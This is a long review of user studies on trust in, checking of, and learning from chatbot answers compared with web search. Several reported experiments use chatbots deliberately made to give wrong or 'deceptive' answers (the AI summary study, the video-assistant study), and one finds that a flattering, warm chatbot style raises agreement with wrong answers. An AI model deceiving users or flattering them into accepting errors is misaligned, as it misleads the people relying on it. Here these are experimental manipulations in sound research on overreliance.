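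If a newspaper article or an encyclopedia entry cites the wrong page, one careful reader can report it and protect everyone else. Chatbot citations lack this safeguard because a chatbot writes each reply for one person, and if that person doesn't open the link, usually nobody does. Being able to check a citation also doesn't justify the extra trust people place in citations they never open.

### Labels that show how reliable an answer is

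Another approach is to tell people directly how reliable an answer is, using what Warren and colleagues call factuality indicators. They tested several in June 2025 with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one screenshot of an unnamed chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers in the design were wrong. One said to water the snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

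Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a label for high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the level was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

| Average rating of accuracy, out of 5 | |
|---|---|
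| Right answers | 3.78 |
| Wrong answers | 3.63 |
| Answers marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked as low confidence | 3.62 |

The confidence level affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Unlike the links in the two 2024 experiments, source icons did not raise trust significantly compared with no indicator, possibly because people saw the icons in screenshots and could not click them.

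Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points on average among people who had seen a correct answer with a confidence indicator, and fell by 1.42 among those who had seen a wrong one. After this feedback, trust no longer differed between indicators, and the feedback affected trust far more than any indicator had.

A label based on good evidence could help more than these random ones, if people understand it. In interviews with eight AI users in March 2025, some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to.

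### Lower trust without lower reliance

Even a display that makes people more sceptical may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the source papers. It marks claims with no support and shows relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer.

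A study using Google's Gemini tested PaperTrail on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written about research on Mars missions. One draft came with PaperTrail and the other with ordinary citations that opened the quoted passage. Participants could ask the chatbot about four papers as they worked. The study measured reliance as the similarity between the original draft and the edited version, where 1 meant no changes.

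With PaperTrail, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. Reliance was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for ordinary citations, a difference that could be due to chance. People also rated PaperTrail less usable, at 4.48 compared with 5.05. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in a limited time left people with less energy for editing. They also suggest that people may have trusted the interface more while trusting the model less.

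The measure of reliance may also have missed real improvements. It is based on how many words people changed, so correcting one false number hardly affects it, while rewriting a sound paragraph for style counts as a large drop in reliance. PaperTrail checked the chatbot's answers but not the draft participants were editing, so they still had to find the faulty sentences themselves. With only 26 participants, the study could not rule out a moderate change in behaviour.

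Other experiments also found that behaviour could change without a detectable change in trust. When Kim and colleagues added "I'm not sure" to medical answers, people followed the AI less but rated it about as trustworthy as before. The designs tested by He and Liu changed how often people opened sources but did not detectably change trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, the AI label made people less willing to share an answer, but its effect on trust was too small to distinguish from chance.

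People's stated trust in a chatbot can differ from how much they rely on it. Someone may distrust a chatbot's draft but keep it because a deadline is near and rewriting would take an hour, or trust a chatbot in general but still check a drug dose. A company that tests a new citation design only by asking people how much they trust it could therefore easily misjudge its effect.

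## When both tools are at hand: who checks the chatbot's answer

At home, anyone who doubts a chatbot's answer can check it in another tab. How well this protects people from wrong answers depends on who checks, which answers they check and what they find. The evidence here comes from single-session experiments in which people had both an AI answer and another source, along with a few surveys and logs. Only one experiment also assigned a group to web search without AI.

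### Six hard questions and a search button

Yazan and colleagues published the fullest study of people with both tools at hand in May 2026, and they had finished the experiment before late November 2025. The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with four options. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 had already answered when the page opened, and it was right on half the questions. Participants could send it messages, press a button that opened Google's plain list of links, or go to any other site.

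Participants' accuracy depended heavily on the chatbot's. The odds of choosing the right option were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right. For an average participant on a question of average difficulty, the study's statistical model implies roughly 73% accuracy when the chatbot was right and 26% when it was wrong, compared with 25% from guessing. These estimates suggest that access to the web did little to help people when the chatbot was wrong.

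The researchers chose questions that chatbots find hard. They had planned to use questions that two AI systems had failed in a public test, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves. They took all the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the mosquito.

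Some of the answers marked wrong were defensible. On the question of when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, the researchers counted 2009 (France) as right and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong. They acknowledge that Estonia was the first to declare internet access a human right, and that the answer depends on what counts as official recognition. People did worst on this question, and someone who chose 2000 after reading about Estonia had not trusted the chatbot blindly. The experiment is therefore a good test of what people do when sources conflict, but a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads them in ordinary use.

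### Why trust helped on some questions and hurt on others

People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, because trust made them more likely to agree with it in both cases. A person whose trust was about one point higher on the seven-point scale had 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right and 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. The chatbot was right half the time, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and trust had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. With a chatbot that is usually right, this tendency to agree would normally improve accuracy.

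Participants were not much better at judging when to doubt the chatbot on a particular question. After each question, they rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who rated it harder were much less likely to agree with the chatbot, which helped them when it was wrong but hurt them more when it was right. Yazan and colleagues take this as evidence that people underestimated the chatbot. But because participants gave their ratings afterwards, some may have rated a question as hard for the chatbot because they had found a page contradicting it.

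Knowing about chatbots was more useful. The researchers asked how well people understood terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt". People who knew more of these terms were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and the study found no evidence that they were less accurate when it was right. They did not check the chatbot's answers more often, so the researchers suggest they were better at judging what they found.

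Participants still ended up fairly confident in their answers, with averages ranging from 7.0 to 8.0 out of 10, although their average familiarity with the topics was only about 2 out of 7. On the internet-access question, where they did worst, their average confidence was 7.5.

### Some people check everything and others nothing

According to the log, most of the 199 participants visited ordinary web pages (pages other than chatbots and AI summaries) either for all six questions or for none. Eighty-two did so for all six and 63 for none, while the other 54 checked only some answers this way. The chatbot's links accounted for 1% of the ordinary pages people visited.

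People with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to send the chatbot another message. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to either behaviour. So few people varied their behaviour that the study could have missed a small difference, but it found no sign that people were good at telling which answers needed checking.

When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided what to believe, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, typically when an answer sounded wrong. But at least 61 of those 115 must have visited ordinary pages for every question or for none. Some may have been selective in other ways, such as how carefully they read or when they consulted another AI tool. Almost everyone in the survey by Warren and colleagues also said they checked only some of the time.

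In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study based on users' written accounts, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer by considering what would happen if it were wrong. Others checked when an answer seemed strange. One participant was more likely to check when the stakes were high, when they knew little about the subject and when the answer seemed illogical. The last condition would not have helped with the mosquito answer, because it sounds logical.

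Showing a chatbot's uncertainty can make people more selective about which answers they check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people using the standard chatbot checked right and wrong answers about equally often. When the chatbot displayed its uncertainty about the answer as a whole, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Marking uncertainty on individual pieces of text produced no clear difference.

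Logs of everyday conversations suggest that attributing claims to sources or expressing uncertainty has only a small effect on what people type next. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot replies and user responses. Replies with either signal tended to precede both checking and outright challenges. Only uncertainty was linked more closely to checking than to challenging, and the difference was small. About 32% of replies attributed information to a source, but only 1.3% contained a web address, so users usually had no link to open. The logs don't show whether people then checked the answers with a search engine.

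### A friendly chatbot and its wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues also gave half the participants a warm chatbot. It presented the same facts as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it. The statistical model's figures imply that an average participant would agree with about 51% of wrong answers from the warm chatbot and 34% from the neutral one. Warmth did not change how often people checked the answers. The researchers suggest that warmth influenced people without their noticing when they had to choose between conflicting sources. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner afterwards, and four of them viewed it negatively.

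The researchers emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers. However, the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong ones). The simplest reading is that a friendly style makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which is harmful when it is wrong and helpful when it is right. This reading is tentative, because the effect across all answers could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy.

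### Other AI tools and ordinary web pages

People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summary, were more accurate. The number of ordinary web pages people visited made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking one AI tool against another can be an alternative to web search.

That advice goes further than the evidence. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a second AI tool, and the people who chose to may have been more careful or more skilled in ways the study didn't measure. The same person was also no more accurate on questions where they used more AI sources than usual. This makes it less likely that the AI sources caused the improvement, though people may have turned to them on the questions they found hardest, which could hide a benefit.

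The link was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting more AI sources was not reliably associated with better answers. A second AI tool may therefore have reassured people about correct answers more than it helped them catch mistakes. Two chatbots that search the same misleading pages can easily make the same mistake.

The choice of questions may explain why ordinary pages didn't help either. Someone who searched could find the chatbot's wrong answer, or another wrong option, on a real website. Yazan and colleagues also argue that people anchored on the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, then accepted a single page that agreed with it. This is plausible, but the extension did not record what people read, and the study had no search-only group for comparison.

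The sample may be unusual too. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew that someone was logging their visits, which could have encouraged them to check the chatbot's answers. Some may also have used another browser window to avoid the logging.

### How confidence rose with both tools

In the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, 22 people explained their thinking aloud as they used Bing search and a GPT-3.5 chatbot side by side. Their confidence rose on all four medical questions, but they became less accurate on two of them. The number who correctly answered whether traction helps low back pain fell from 13 to 3, while average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 out of 7. The number who correctly answered whether melatonin helps with jet lag rose from 12 to 21.

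Misplaced trust appeared with both tools, but Mayerhofer and colleagues considered it a particular problem with the chatbot. They base this on participants' comments, since the study's confidence scores are not broken down by tool. One participant was bothered that the chatbot gave no source and said there was no way to verify the answer, but then claimed to trust it "100%". Another accepted an answer because it sounded logical.

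Early experiences affected which tool people chose later. Some participants noticed that the chatbot handled an early question quickly and relied on it more for the next ones. One participant, who had struggled to piece together an answer from both tools, then said of the chatbot, "I've kind of taken a liking to it now". This participant praised its reliability and then gave a wrong answer. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they learned from the early questions how easy the chatbot was to use, but not how accurate it was.

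People also had different reasons for switching in each direction. Eight of them moved from search to the chatbot, 12 times in all, because the search results hadn't given them what they wanted. They tended not to leave the chatbot for that reason, because it always produced something that answered the question. When they went back to search, they mostly wanted to verify the chatbot's answer.

People almost never checked answers when they used only the chatbot. In one of those 17 sessions, a participant asked which studies showed that antioxidants help with fertility problems, and ended up with the right answer. Five of the 22 people used none of the main forms of verification on any question, while others verified on every question. There was a similar split in Yazan and colleagues' log.

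Verification had almost no correlation with being right (0.03). People who used only search were right in 20 of 26 sessions, those who used only the chatbot in 13 of 17, and those who used both in 21 of 45. Part of the reason for the lower rate with both tools is that people tended to use both on the two hardest questions, about antioxidants and traction. Even on those questions, people who used only search were right more often, in 5 or 6 of 11 sessions by the published counts, compared with 5 or 6 of 29 for people who used both. People used only the chatbot in four sessions on these questions and were right in at most one.

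This is another case in which consulting both tools did not prevent errors. It doesn't show that adding a chatbot made people less accurate, since the numbers are small and people may have turned to a second tool because they were already struggling.

### A wrong summary above the links

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, ran a randomised experiment in which 261 people each researched one of three of the same medical questions. One group had ordinary search results. Another had the same kind of results below an AI summary written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to give the wrong answer if someone searched for a direct answer. A third group had the misleading summary and also a "copilot", a chatbot that coached people on how to judge sources but would not answer the question.

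| | Links only | Wrong AI summary | Wrong AI summary and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong summary lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points, even though the links were directly below it, and it seems to have discouraged people from opening those links. Confidence hardly differed between the groups. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is stronger evidence than the previous two studies that a wrong AI answer misleads people who have search results in front of them, though it doesn't show how often real summaries are wrong.

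The copilot did not clearly help. Accuracy with the copilot was 14 points lower than in the links-only group, although Bink and colleagues say the two matched, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was real. Nearly everyone used the copilot, most of them before searching, and conversations lasted three minutes on average. The researchers suggest the conversations left people with less energy for the search results. One participant complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you", but some liked being made to think.

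Across all groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. This comparison overstates the benefit of clicking, because the group without a wrong summary also clicked the most.

The search results had their own bias, with about twice as many extracts answering yes as no. Of people's first clicks on each query, 56% went to a result whose extract answered only yes, and 1.8% to one that answered only no. Across the three groups, 89% of people were right about melatonin, where the correct answer is yes, but only 42% were right about antioxidants and 33% about traction, where it is no. That pattern helps explain why accuracy fell on the same two questions in Mayerhofer and colleagues' study. Searching to check a wrong answer can make people more confident in it if most of the pages they find give the same answer.

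In the 2024 think-aloud study by Wardle and colleagues, no participant reported ending a search at Google's AI Overview. But the participants knew a researcher was watching, the feature was new to them, and one remembered its notorious advice to eat rocks.

### Search results beside right and wrong answers

Checking works better when the search results are good. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people in the United States to judge answers that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 had written in August 2024. Each person saw nine answers, three true, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of it.

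| Average rating, out of 5 | No search results | Three results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of slightly wrong answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of badly wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence about true answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence about slightly wrong answers | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence about badly wrong answers | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

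Search results helped people tell true answers from false ones. The gap between their ratings of true and slightly wrong answers was 0.32 points without results, 0.62 with three results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Only people who ran their own search gave true answers higher ratings than the group without results did. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system presents evidence for its own answer, though they did not test this explanation.

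The improvement was modest, given that about 91% of the search results in both groups included a correct answer. Even people who searched for themselves rated slightly wrong answers at 3.42, above the middle of the scale. They were most confident about true answers, which is a good sign for calibration. Their confidence about slightly wrong answers was also a little higher than in the other groups, but this could be due to chance.

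In this experiment people had to look at search results, whereas Yazan and colleagues studied whether people choose to. Searches on Nahar and colleagues' questions usually turned up the right answer, while searches on the other experiments' questions often led to pages that supported a wrong one. Users can't easily tell in advance which kind of question they have.

### Finding facts in a video

Checking an answer against a video takes longer than scanning a page. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people in the US and UK three rounds of questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three questions and three YouTube videos that contained the answers. Some people were given videos of under a minute, and others videos of up to about four minutes.

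One group had only the videos. The others could also ask an assistant running on Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For some of them, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds and then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third. No group was assigned web search, so the experiment compares using AI with going directly to the source.

Without AI, people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a video were less accurate than those who had, by about 30 percentage points for short videos and 37 for long ones. With the helpful assistant, these gaps shrank to 5 and 8 points. The assistant also saved time, especially on long videos.

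When the assistant began giving deceptive answers, accuracy fell to around 20% on questions where people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. They hadn't watched it for about 45% of answers with short videos and 60% with long ones. When people had watched it, their accuracy was only 5 to 9 points lower than that of the group without AI. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group. People chose what to watch, so those who watched the relevant part may also have been more careful in other ways.

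A minority did react to the false answers. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. The assistant also saved people less time when it was deceptive, which Møller and colleagues attribute to extra checking by those who became suspicious.

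Most people, however, had been checking the assistant less. Between the first and third rounds, the share of answers for which they used the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. The researchers see a growing risk of overreliance. Relying on the assistant more was a reasonable response to two rounds of accurate answers, but it left people exposed when the assistant changed without warning.

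### How people check a chatbot differently from Google

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the Technion in Israel watched 30 adults research everyday scientific questions with both Google and Bing Chat, which searched the web and cited its sources (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026, *When the source is a bot*). Everyone first advised a friend on whether to buy an expensive juice "detox", then chose a second topic, such as Ritalin for children or radiation from wireless routers. The researchers interviewed the participants afterwards.

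On Google, all 30 people consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as the health ministry, even when these weren't at the top of the results. Few checked who had written a page, although 26 said in interviews that the author's expertise mattered. Being watched probably made them more thorough than usual.

The same people who had compared sources on Google to see whether they agreed used Bing Chat differently: half of them opened its citations to see whether it had summarised them correctly. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues call this "representation evaluation". It can show that a page was summarised incorrectly, but it can't show that an accurately summarised page is bad, or that the chatbot, which chose the sources, left out pages that disagree.

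Twelve people judged the chatbot by the kinds of sources it listed, usually relying on names they recognised. Twelve also described machines as more objective or knowledgeable than people. "This technology knows everything," one said. "What do I know compared to it?" The researchers saw nothing similar with Google.

More than half the participants also used the tools to look for support for what they already believed. One opponent of Ritalin dismissed an official health website's advice, then asked the chatbot about side effects and kept the same opinion. Nobody looked for the scientific consensus with either tool. The study was small and most participants had little experience with AI, so these habits may not be typical of today's users.

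Every participant asked the chatbot at least two questions, but none asked why it had chosen its sources or what expertise those sources had, even though the researchers had shown them how in an introductory session. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask such questions. The advice is reasonable if people then open the sources and judge them for themselves.

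## What people learn from a chatbot and from web links

Someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot can understand the subject better or worse than someone who finds the same answer through web links, and accuracy scores don't measure this difference. Most of the evidence on learning comes from single-session experiments that randomly assigned people to a chatbot or web search and then examined what they wrote or remembered. One study tested people again a week later, and another had them learn with the same tool for eight days.

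### Advice for a friend with a garden

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, October 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, seven with 10,462 people in total. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They learned about planting one from either ChatGPT (Hedrih doesn't name the model version) or Google, then wrote advice for the friend.

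ChatGPT and Google may have given people different facts. To control for this, Melumad and Yun had 1,979 people type a single query and then showed them all the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google to learn about healthier living, one group from its ordinary results and the other from its AI Overview.

Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. People who learned from links wrote longer advice with more original content, and their texts resembled one another less. Similar differences appeared even when the summaries came with live web links, perhaps because people rarely open the links in AI answers.

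infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 other people rated some of the advice without knowing which tool the writers had used. They found the advice based on summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The difference was therefore visible to readers as well as to the writers. But long, detailed advice can seem helpful even when some of the details are wrong, and the ratings don't show whether the advice would have worked.

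Hedrih and infoDOCKET report the direction of these differences but not their size. In an experiment with a thousand or more people, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so "shallower" could describe a serious loss or a slight one.

### The work that a summary takes over

Melumad and Yun argue that finding and combining information helps people learn, and that a summary spares them this work. People who read a summary then know the subject less deeply, care less about the advice they give, and write thinner advice that others find less persuasive.

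In *Learning and Engaging With AI*, Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026) describe a related idea from psychology, "desirable difficulties", which are obstacles that help people remember because overcoming them takes effort. They also note that too many difficulties get in the way of learning. The idea doesn't imply that search always teaches more, since a beginner who opens ten contradictory pages may learn less than one who reads a clear summary.

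The experiment with identical information supports Melumad and Yun's explanation, because differences in the facts can't account for its result. But people with summaries also spent less time learning, so they may have learned less because they stopped sooner rather than because the facts came already combined.

People who used summaries rated their learning lower, so they seem to have been at least partly aware of the loss. In the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, by contrast, people became more confident even on questions where they became less accurate. But Melumad and Yun's participants each used only one format, so they had no direct comparison and may have judged their learning by their effort. People can also know that they learned little without knowing which of the things they learned are wrong.

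### Weaker arguments after the same twenty minutes

*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) reports an older experiment, run in April and May 2023, in which 91 students at a German university were randomly assigned to use Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Both groups had exactly 20 minutes to find out whether a friend called Paul should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The students then wrote a recommendation without looking back at the web pages or the chat.

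The ChatGPT group found the research less mentally demanding than the Google group did, but gave fewer reasons for their recommendations. Stadler and colleagues counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as the risk of inhaling particles from a spray. ChatGPT users mentioned 1.20 on average and Google users 1.87. The two groups' recommendations were similar, with 28 of the 44 ChatGPT users and 24 of the 47 Google users in favour of the sunscreen, a difference that could be due to chance.

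The score counts the points students made and doesn't measure how well they judged the evidence. A student could earn one point for saying the risks were low and another for saying they were high or uncertain.

Stadler and colleagues argue that Google users did better because they spent more mental effort making sense of the material. Their statistical analysis fits this, but they measured effort with a questionnaire that included the statement that it was difficult to connect the main content. Students could have agreed with that because they were confused. The researchers also point out that ChatGPT users might have needed much less than the 20 minutes, so the groups may not have spent equal time working.

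### Writing less and knowing less

Advice written minutes after reading depends on the writer's effort as well as their knowledge. Hedrih notes that Melumad and Yun's participants received the same pay regardless of the quality of their advice. Random assignment should have made the groups equally motivated at the start, but reading a summary may have made people less willing to write at length, so short advice may understate what they knew.

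Melumad and Yun's experiments judged learning by what people reported and wrote, not by a test of what they knew. Gizmodo's introduction to Melumad's article *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* therefore goes too far in saying that AI summaries were less educational "in virtually all the ways that matter". Melumad and Yun suggest more cautiously that chatbots may be less useful than search for learning how to do things. That is plausible, but the gardening experiment didn't test it directly, because participants didn't have to plant anything.

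*Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) found no such disadvantage for a chatbot. Its 194 participants, about two-thirds of them in South Africa, each used either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to learn about one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They listed arguments on both sides before and after.

| Average | Chatbot | Search engine |
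|---|---|---|
| Arguments not listed before | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Quality of reasoning, out of 4 | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| How much people felt they had learned, out of 5 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Time with the tool | 8.0 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

The chatbot users spent more time than the search users, whereas Melumad and Yun's summary readers spent less, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that the chatbot may have been more engaging, or that its long replies took time to read. If so, its users spent more time without learning more.

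The topics also made differences in learning hard to detect. Most people already know some arguments about school uniforms, and an argument counted as new if the person hadn't listed it earlier, even if they had known it for years. The results are compatible with a modest effect in either direction, from chatbot users adding about 0.4 fewer arguments than search users to adding about 0.8 more.

### A test one week later

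People forget much of what they could recall right after reading, and they might forget it faster with one tool than with the other. Yang, Urgo and colleagues tested this in *Search+Chat* (2025) with 40 people from a university mailing list for undergraduates. Participants had 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis, two processes by which substances move and mix. Half used only Bing search, while the other half also had a GPT-3.5 chatbot beside the results. The chatbot gave background on each search, suggested related concepts and answered questions.

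Everyone took the same 18-question test before the session, straight after it and a week later. The researchers measured each person's gain as a share of the improvement still possible:

(later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would have a gain of 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5.

| Median gain | Search only | Search and chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.067 |
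| One week later | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.208 |

The gap between the two groups' medians was 0.21 both at first and a week later, though Yang and colleagues describe the chatbot group's advantage as less pronounced after the week. The advantage did shrink slightly by another measure, which pairs every person who had the chatbot with every person who didn't. The one with the chatbot had the higher gain in about 67% of pairs at first and 62% a week later, counting ties as half. With only 20 people in each group, the advantage could be due to chance at both times. Still, the study found no sign that adding a chatbot made people forget more.

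The chatbot group spent a median of 13 minutes reading web pages, compared with 21 for the search-only group. They used search more for overviews, pictures and practice questions, and the chatbot more for explanations and examples. They trusted the chatbot's information less than the search results (5 against 6.5 out of 7). Although their scores improved more than the search-only group's, they didn't feel that they had learned more. How much people feel they have learned may therefore be a poor guide to which tool teaches them more.

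The effect on learning may also depend on whether the chatbot gives answers or hints. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 students practised maths problems and then took an exam without notes. Students who had practised with ChatGPT did worst. Students who had used a version that gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised without AI. None of these groups used web search.

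*The calculator analogy* cites four reviews from 2025, each combining many studies, that linked language models to moderate or large improvements in achievement. These reviews cover education in general, so they also don't show how a chatbot compares with a page of links.

### Remembering what you copied

Marois and colleagues asked adults to write 12 short answers each to questions such as what threatens sea turtles, then gave them an unexpected memory test about half an hour after the last answer. One group used the web without AI. The other used Phi-3, a small language model well behind current chatbots, and could check its answers on the web. The analysis covered 56 adults.

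The two groups' written answers were about equally good, with scores of 53.0% for the web group and 54.1% for the chatbot group. On the memory test, the web group scored 50.6% and the chatbot group 43.3%, but this difference could be due to chance. Scores varied so much between people that the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points in the chatbot group's favour to 18 points in the web group's.

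Chatbot users who checked the web at least once scored 51.2% on the memory test, while those who never checked scored 29.8%. Checking may have helped them remember, but the people who chose to check may also have been more interested or more careful. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024), an experiment with 92 people, found that passive learning depended more on students' competence than on whether they used a chatbot, a search engine or books.

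People pasted in the whole answer for 49% of questions in the web group and 58% in the chatbot group. The more often people did this, the less they remembered.

People in the web group who wrote better answers also tended to remember more, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was only 0.07 in the chatbot group. This contrast is tentative because each group had fewer than 30 people, but it suggests that a good answer may be weaker evidence of learning when the writer had a chatbot's help. Blind ratings of the advice that participants wrote in Melumad and Yun's study can't replace a later test of the writers' memory.

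### Eight days of learning about nutrition

Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) studied learning under conditions closer to everyday life in *Learning by Chatting?*. They randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google for at least 10 minutes a day over eight days. The Google group turned off AI Overviews. Participants kept a diary of how they found information and took a test at the end.

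Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group completed the study. Some dropped out because the diary was too demanding, and the researchers removed others who kept submitting poor entries. Those who remained in the two groups may no longer have been comparable, even though they had similar scores on a short test at the start.

The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 out of 17 on the final test, and the Google group averaged 12.86. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069 from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.14, so the evidence that Google users learned more is weak.

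The groups differed most clearly on a question about reading a nutrition label, which 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group answered correctly. Before the study, they had done about equally well on it (64% and 62%). ChatGPT users also did worse on a question comparing animal and plant protein. However, the researchers compared the groups on each of nine multiple-choice questions, and neither difference would be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

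The diaries suggest why ChatGPT might have taught people less about labels. One user wished it could show "an example of a real nutrition label", and another complained that it had no visual examples. These are problems with what ChatGPT showed people, and a better answer could fix them without making anyone compare web pages. Other differences had more to do with how people used the two tools:

| Share of diary entries describing this | ChatGPT | Google |
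|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Choosing information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a ready-made plan, list or similar | 47% | 6% |

Some of the narrow questions were personal. One ChatGPT user gave their height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient to eat, while a Google user looked up the amounts recommended for a balanced meal. General recommendations are easier to apply to someone else or to a new situation, though the personal answer may be more useful that day.

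How much learning matters depends on what people want from the tool. One ChatGPT user planned to keep using it for meal plans because making them had always been overwhelming. This person may care more about getting a workable plan than about learning to write one. But someone who never learns what a balanced meal contains will find it harder to notice when the chatbot's plan is bad.

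## What each tool does to beliefs on disputed questions

Whether the government should forgive student loans depends partly on what people value, so researchers can't mark opinions on it right or wrong. Instead, they look at whether people hear fewer sides with one tool than another, whether they adopt the tool's view, and whether they end up knowing more or less about the facts. These are separate questions, because someone can learn true things from only one side, or hear both sides and still adopt the tool's view.

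Most of the evidence comes from single-session experiments, some of which compared chatbots with search. One field experiment followed chatbot users for eight weeks, but it had no search group.

### One-sided questions in chat and search

For *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao randomly assigned 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. One group used a search page, another used a chatbot running on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a third used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three tools drew on the same 47 documents: 18 for, 20 against and 9 neutral. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

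Participants stated their opinion, made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay. Coders who did not know which tool each query came from marked it as agreeing with the person's opinion, opposing it or neither. For someone in favour of funding sanctuary cities, a query about the benefits counted as agreeing. The score for one-sided querying was the percentage of agreeing queries minus the percentage of opposing ones, so a person with three agreeing queries and two opposing ones would score 60 − 40 = 20%.

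The average score was 1.5% with search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so a score of 15% means roughly one more agreeing than opposing query for every two people. That is a real difference from search, but most queries took neither side.

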